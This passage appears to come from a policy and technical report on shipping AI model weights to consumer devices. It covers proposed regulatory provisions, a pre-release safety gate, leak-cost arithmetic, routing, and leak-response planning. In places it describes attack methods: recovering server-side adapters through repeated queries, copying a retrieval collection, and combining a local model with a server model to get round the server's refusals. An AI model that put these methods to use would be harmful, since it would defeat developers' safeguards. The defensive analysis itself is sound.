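The defender is right about current models, but that is a weak reason to leave the wording alone. A company can easily accept a clearer definition while device models are harmless, but will find it harder after putting a dangerous model on a hundred million phones. Meta's definition of frontier AI partly solves this by including a model at least as advanced as one the company previously found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Such a test could catch a dangerous small model that falls below the computing thresholds for advanced models.

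### Wording that would close it

A framework or statute could close the gap with six provisions:

1. A developer exposes a model's weights when it puts them on hardware controlled by neither the developer nor a contractor bound to protect them. Encryption, a closed licence or a hidden folder does not change this.
2. Before exposing the weights, the developer must assess the model as it would an open-weight release, including without filters and after fine-tuning.
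3. The developer may assess it as a closed model only if independent testers have tried and failed to extract a usable copy from the least protected device. The testers must have the resources of the attacker that the model's required security level is meant to stop.
4. A model's weights are publicly available for download only if its developer has deliberately published them.
5. A developer that learns of a usable extracted copy must update its risk assessment and inform the regulator, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
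6. These duties apply to any model that reaches a dangerous capability threshold after fine-tuning, whatever computing power went into its training.

The first provision's definition depends on who controls the hardware, which is easier to establish than whether a model is "released". It covers a phone whose buyer has only clicked to accept a licence, but not a rented data centre whose operator has agreed to protect the weights.

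The exception for tested protection gives developers a reason to build better hardware, but few could use it for a dangerous model. If a model needed level 3 security, the device's protection would have to withstand an attack by ten experts with physical access to the device, several months to work and a $1 million budget.

Requiring deliberate publication would prevent a theft or a hidden download from ending anyone's security duties. But some developers would then have to keep protecting a model weaker than one already circulating without permission. In that case, a regulator could waive the duty after confirming that the stronger model was easy to find and run.

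The sixth provision needs a quick way to decide which models to examine closely, or every maker of a small model would have to pay for a full fine-tuning study. A developer could first compare its model with open-weight models that run on the same hardware and whose test results after fine-tuning are already published. If its model scored clearly lower on every relevant test, a short record of the comparison would be enough.

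## Deciding which model ships and which stays on the server

A developer can first check whether the model is safe to expose, then compare the money saved by shipping it with the money a leak would cost, and finally divide the product's features between the device and the server. A model that fails the safety check stays on the server, however much money shipping it would save. The developer can still start with a rough estimate of the saving, to avoid running an expensive fine-tuning test on a model that would save almost nothing.

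### The safety gate

A model passes if the developer would be willing to publish its weights. Four findings should stop it from shipping:

1. Without filters and after fine-tuning, the model crosses the developer's fixed limit on dangerous abilities, or adds substantially to what people can already download.
2. The model repeats private text from its own training data or its teacher's.
3. Attacks developed on it work clearly better against the company's server model than attacks developed on a free model.
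4. A contract with a data supplier or the owner of a teacher model forbids distributing the weights.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Retraining can remove private text, different filters on the server can weaken attacks that work on both the device and server models, and a supplier may agree to new terms. Dangerous abilities are harder to remove, so a model that has them usually stays on a server.

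The check that decides whether a model ships has to cover everything the model can do, even if the company plans only harmless features. Apple (2025), for example, introduced a framework that gives app developers direct access to its on-device model, and they can build things Apple never planned.

Refusing to ship any model above a fixed limit on harm is less precise than putting a price on the harm and subtracting it from the saving, but it is harder to argue away. Suppose that shipping a model would save $200 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $10,000, and under a fixed limit the developer would give up $200 million to avoid it. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance. If the real figure is one in fifty, the expected harm equals the whole saving, and the developer would find out only afterwards. The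 developer also has a reason to prefer the low estimate, because it keeps the saving while strangers suffer the harm. While ordinary phone models stay far below the limit, the developer gives up little by applying it.

Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the launch should sign the test result. The signed result needs an expiry date, after which the testers repeat their work.

### The economic comparison

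Suppose that a company's phone model has passed the gate, and that running it locally would save $20 million a year after the costs of downloads and testing. The company also earns something from being the only one with this model. A leak would end that advantage:

expected loss = monthly value of exclusivity × (months that matter − expected protected months)

At a monthly break rate of 0.25, the delay formula gives 3.8 protected months in 12, which leaves 8.2 exposed.

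| Exclusivity is worth | Expected loss | Saving | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million a month | $16.4 million | $20 million | +$3.6 million | Ship |
| $5 million a month | $41 million | $20 million | −$21 million | Serve |

The two options break even when exclusivity is worth about $2.4 million a month.

These are averages, and the actual result depends on when the weights leak. At $2 million a month, the company comes out behind only if the leak happens in the first two months. The chance of that is 39%, and even a leak on the first day would leave the company only $4 million worse off. At $5 million a month, the company comes out behind if the leak happens in the first eight months. The chance of that is 86%, and the company could end up $40 million worse off. A small firm might reasonably refuse that risk even if the average looked better.

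Stronger protection can reverse the decision on the $5 million model. At a break rate of 0.02, the exposed time is only 1.3 months and the expected loss falls to $6.7 million. The company could then spend up to $13.3 million on the protection and still do better than if it served the model. But if it ships the same weights on ten kinds of device, each with an independent break rate of 0.02, the exposed time rises to 7.5 months and the expected loss to about $37 million. The company might ship the model only on its best-protected phone, but it would need to recalculate the saving for the smaller number of devices.

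The model's aging can also change the decision. If free models will catch up in six months, only those six months matter. At the original rate of 0.25, the model is exposed for an expected 2.9 of those months. At $5 million a month, the expected loss is $14.5 million, so shipping is the better choice.

The monthly value of exclusivity is the hardest figure to estimate, and companies can easily set it too high. It is the profit the company would lose each month after outsiders had the file, regardless of how much it has already spent on training. That loss may be lower than expected because an established rival might not dare to use the file. The company can test its estimate by giving users two versions of the product, one with its own model and one with the best free model that runs on the same device. If users can't tell them apart, exclusivity is worth close to nothing.

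This arithmetic doesn't apply to a model that fails the gate. If fine-tuning turned the $2 million model into a useful guide to making a pathogen, the company would keep it off devices even if shipping it saved $200 million.

### Dividing the product by feature

Few products need the same model for everything, so the company can decide feature by feature. It needs to know whether the local model is good enough on the weakest supported device, how long the prompts are, whether the feature must work offline, and whether misuse would call for an investigation.

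| Feature | Where it runs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typing suggestions | Device | Short prompts, used constantly |
| Summaries of private notes | Device | Sensitive text that a small model handles well |
| Questions about a 100-page contract | Confidential server | Too long for the phone |
| Agent that browses and buys things | Ordinary server with logs | Needs a stronger model, and misuse may show only as a pattern |

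A 100-page contract is about 65,000 tokens. Gemini Nano processes 940 input tokens a second on a Pixel 10 Pro, so it would need more than a minute to process the contract before producing any output, even if it accepted a prompt that long.

Apple divided the work similarly in June 2026. Expressive voices and dictation run on AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of its two device models. On the server, AFM 3 Cloud does general work, ADM 3 Cloud generates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles agentic tool use and complex reasoning. A year earlier, the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) described only one device model, with about 3 billion parameters, and one server model.

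Apple gives two reasons for the arrangement, users' privacy and the limits of working memory, and doesn't mention the theft of weights. Its effort to fit 20 billion parameters on a phone suggests that it ships the largest model the hardware allows and that the risk of extraction did not set the limit. This is inferred from the design, and Apple may have run safety tests that it hasn't described.

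### Publishing the model before shipping it

Google reduced the harm a leak of Gemini Nano 4 could do by publishing its base model. On 2 April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence, which lets people use, alter and redistribute the model, and said Gemma 4 was the base for Gemini Nano 4. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, Nano 4 Fast comes from Gemma's E2B size and Nano 4 Full from E4B.

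The finished version followed in the summer on seven phones. Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* lists them as four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables.

Google has said little about how Nano 4 differs from Gemma 4. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, mention "additional performance optimizations" and promise that code written for Gemma 4 will run on Nano 4 without changes. Google may also add adapters for particular features, as it did with the previous Nano, according to thenote.app's *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Some hardware tuning is available for Gemma 4 as well. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reported in July that Google was offering developers a build of Gemma 4 E2B optimised for the Pixel's own chip.

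If those are the only differences, the value of exclusivity in the economic comparison is near zero, and so is the expected loss, however quickly the protection fails. Google still gives up whatever it could have earned by keeping the base model to itself. It also has to pass the safety gate before publication, because that is the irreversible step.

Google's stated reasons are that local models protect privacy and cost developers less, and that an early release lets developers prepare their apps. It hasn't said that it published Gemma 4 because people can extract the weights from phones. The order of events is consistent with Google expecting extraction, but also with Google simply wanting more developers to use its models.

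Microsoft is doing something similar with one of its two new device models. In June 2026, it announced Aion 1.0 Instruct for everyday text work and Aion 1.0 Plan for agents, and promised to publish Instruct's weights in July (*Build 2026*, 2026). *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced Instruct's general availability on 19 November, under the permissive MIT licence. For the Windows release, *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) gives late November for the first test users and late January as the target for everyone else.

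Aion Instruct has 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 3.8 billion for the model it replaces in Windows, but it accepts prompts about nine times as long. Microsoft appears to have chosen a smaller model to reach more devices rather than to improve security. It explained that the hardware requirements of the older model in its Edge browser had kept it off many devices, and that the new one can run without a graphics chip (Microsoft, 2026).

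Aion 1.0 Plan is the bigger test of Microsoft's judgement. It has 14 billion parameters, is built to carry out long tasks, and can call tools and direct other agents. Microsoft plans to ship it as part of Windows on capable computers, but in June announced open weights only for Instruct. Even if Microsoft keeps Plan closed, the weights will be on hardware that customers control, and a skilled owner may be able to extract them. For the gate, the useful comparison is between Plan and free models of similar size that can also use tools, after testers have fine-tuned both.

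| Company | On devices | Has the company published the weights? | Reasons it gives for running locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | AFM 3 Core and Core Advanced | No | Privacy |
| Google | Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full | The base models, yes | Privacy, cost |
| Microsoft | Aion Instruct; Aion 1.0 Plan announced | Instruct, yes | Cost, speed, privacy |

Microsoft puts the most weight on cost. It wrote in June that agents were driving up cloud costs, and that "frontier models tackle frontier problems, while everything else runs locally at scale". Microsoft's support note *KB5096573* lists fast responses and local data as advantages of the older Windows model. The Thurrott article *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows* (2026) adds that local models have kept improving. None of the three companies gives the risk of extraction as a reason for its choices.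 They may have considered it and found their device models harmless, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements.

### Options between shipping and withholding

A company that doesn't want to ship its best model can ship part of what it does.

| Option | What stays secret | What an extractor still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller model | The current model's extra ability | Everything in the shipped model |
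| Narrow task model | General abilities | That one skill, and a private copy to test against |
| Adapter on the server | The specialised skill | The base model |
| Retrieval on the server | Most of the document collection | The model, and any passages it fetches |
| Routing | The server model | The local model and the routing rules |

**An older model** is a good candidate to ship if free models have already caught up with it, because shipping it then adds little risk and gives up little competitive advantage. But a retired server model didn't have to meet the standard for public weights when it was deployed. It may have memorised customers' text, and if the current server model descends from it, attacks developed on the old model may also work on the current one. A new small model trained to ship on devices is often safer.

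**A narrow model** is less risky to ship. Microsoft's browser now has separate local models for speech recognition and for translation across more than 145 languages. A translation model can't plan a break-in, and an attacker would gain little by trying to teach it to. But some narrow models, such as security tools, can still help people who want to misuse them. If a company puts a scam detector on the device, scammers can rewrite a message in private until the detector accepts it.

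**Adapters** are harder to separate from the device than they look. An adapter changes the model's calculations in every layer it covers, usually like this:

y = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the base model's weight matrix, and the much smaller matrices A and B are the adapter. To keep an adapter secret, a company has to run it on the server together with the base model. Leaving W on the phone and computing only BAx on the server would be slow, because every layer would need an exchange between the two. With 30 layers and 50 milliseconds for each exchange, a single token would take 1.5 seconds. This split would also expose the adapter. BA is a fixed linear rule, so if x has 2,048 numbers, the phone's owner can collect the server's replies to 2,048 independent inputs and solve for BA exactly. Apple runs both the base model and the adapters on the server for its image model, where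 the adapters handle features such as Spatial Reframing in Photos.

Shipping the adapter also creates maintenance work. When Windows moves to Aion Instruct, most apps will need no changes, but Al-Joundi warns that developers who trained custom adapters for the old model will have to act.

**Retrieval** keeps the model on the phone and the reference material on the server. The phone sends a search to the server, and the local model writes an answer from the few passages it gets back. The company can correct or remove a document for everyone at once, which it can't do with knowledge in shipped weights. However, the server sees the searches, so users lose some privacy. A patient user can also copy the collection. If it has a million passages and each search returns five new ones, copying all of it takes 200,000 searches. At 1,000 searches a day per device, that would take 200 days with one device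 or ten days with twenty.

Retrieval can also undo a safety measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without dangerous biology information could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. A company that has filtered its training data therefore needs to filter the documents its model can retrieve in the same way.

### How routing works and fails

With routing, the local model answers easy requests and a server answers hard ones. The simplest router is a fixed rule for each feature. Other routers decide for each request, some by using a small classifier to estimate its difficulty. Others let the local model start answering, then send the request to the server if the model's next-word probabilities indicate low confidence.

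Routing usually saves less than the share of easy requests suggests. Suppose that 20% of requests are hard. The router correctly sends 90% of those to the server, but it also sends 10% of the easy ones:

requests sent to the server: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

If a hard request uses five times as many tokens as an easy one, the server handles 54% of all tokens, even though 80% of requests are easy enough for the phone. The company therefore saves 46% of its server bill.

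The remaining hard requests, 2% of the total, stay on the phone by mistake. If 100 million devices each make 20 requests a day, that is 40 million misrouted requests a day. If the local model gets 60% of them wrong, users receive 24 million bad answers a day, many of them as fluent as the good ones. The company can reduce this number by sending more requests to the server, but that costs more.

Routing errors are more serious with agents because an agent routes many steps within one task. If each step has a 2% chance of staying on the phone when it should go to the server, a 20-step task has a 33% chance of at least one such error. Thurrott expects Windows to combine cloud agents with local sub-agents, so a weak local model's mistake could pass unnoticed into a stronger model's work.

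When a device loses its connection, it can't send hard requests to the server. The product should tell the user and offer to wait until the connection returns. If it answers with the local model without a warning, users will get a worse answer than they would online and won't know why. Users also need a setting that keeps chosen text on the device, because a router that judges only difficulty can send a medical letter to the server just because it is long.

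Routing doesn't make the local model safe, because anyone who extracts a copy can ignore the router. It can even help an attacker, who can ask the stronger server model innocent-looking technical questions and use the local model for the parts the server would refuse. The company should test the two models together for this kind of attack. It should also assume that the device's owner can force every request to the server, and set usage limits on the server.

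### Signs of a bad decision

A leak doesn't prove that a company was wrong to ship, since a sound decision allows for one. A year without a leak doesn't prove that it was right either. The records from the time of the decision are better evidence. These are warning signs:

- The case for shipping fails if someone extracts the weights.
- Testers examined only the finished app, with its filters on.
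- The saving leaves out downloads, testing and requests that still go to the server.
- The manager responsible for the product's revenue also approved the safety result.
- The company's answer to a dangerous discovery is to withdraw the model.
- A better free model already runs on the same hardware, but the company keeps its own on a server for fear of misuse.

The last of these is overly cautious. The caution may still be justified if the model contains unusual information, which should then be described in the records.

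### Preparing for the day of a leak

A company that ships weights should prepare its response to a public copy of them before launch. The people who tested the model may have left by the time a copy appears, and reporters and customers will want answers within hours. The company should keep a file with the results of tests run without safeguards, a list of which release went to which devices, a draft public statement, and the addresses of anyone it would need to warn. Lawyers can also draft takedown notices before launch.

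The shipped files should contain nothing that would make the leak worse. Anyone who unpacks an app and finds a password or access key can use the company's server at the company's expense, or reach data behind it. Each device should instead get its own short-lived credentials from the server. Before every release, someone outside the development team should unpack the finished product and search it for keys, internal addresses, hidden prompts and the names of unannounced products. If they find a key, the company has to cancel it as well as delete it from the next version, because the old version is still on people's devices.

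A watermark can help show where a suspicious copy of a model came from. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds an ownership watermark to models inside finished Android apps. The tool extracts the model, makes the file writable, changes some of the weights and rebuilds the app. The changed model gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The owner can then test a suspected copy through its ordinary interface, even if the thief has encrypted the file.

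A few triggers are enough to make an accidental match unlikely. An unmarked model that sorts images into ten categories might have a one-in-ten chance of giving the chosen answer to each trigger. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least eight out of ten triggers is about one in 2.7 million.

Huang and colleagues' tool could insert a mark in 327 of 403 real apps, or 81%. That figure doesn't measure how often the mark would survive a determined thief. They mainly tested small image-recognition models, so a company would need its own tests on a language model, where heavy fine-tuning might erase the mark.

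Microsoft added an invisible watermark to the text Aion Instruct writes, to meet rules in some regions on identifying AI output. The watermark may help someone recognise a generated paragraph, but unlike a mark on the weights, it isn't designed to show which computer a weights file came from.

A company can mark each release and each kind of device separately, so that it can tell from a leaked copy which protection failed. This is usually more useful than knowing which customer's copy leaked. Marking every customer's copy differently could in principle trace a leak to one device, but it is much more expensive because the company would have to produce and deliver millions of different files. Two owners could also compare their copies, find the differences and try to remove them.

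Finally, one named person needs the authority to act, with a deputy for holidays and nights. On the first day that person has to:

1. confirm that the file is genuine and identify the release;
2. compare the release's test results with the current open-weight models;
3. cancel any exposed keys and change any filters that the server shares with the device;
4. warn affected software makers, partners and regulators;
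5. decide whether to request takedowns and what to tell the public;
6. stop the next release if it relies on the protection that failed.

A rehearsal before launch will show whether this person can do these things in practice. Stopping a release is the task most likely to cause trouble, because the product team may believe that only its own manager can order it.
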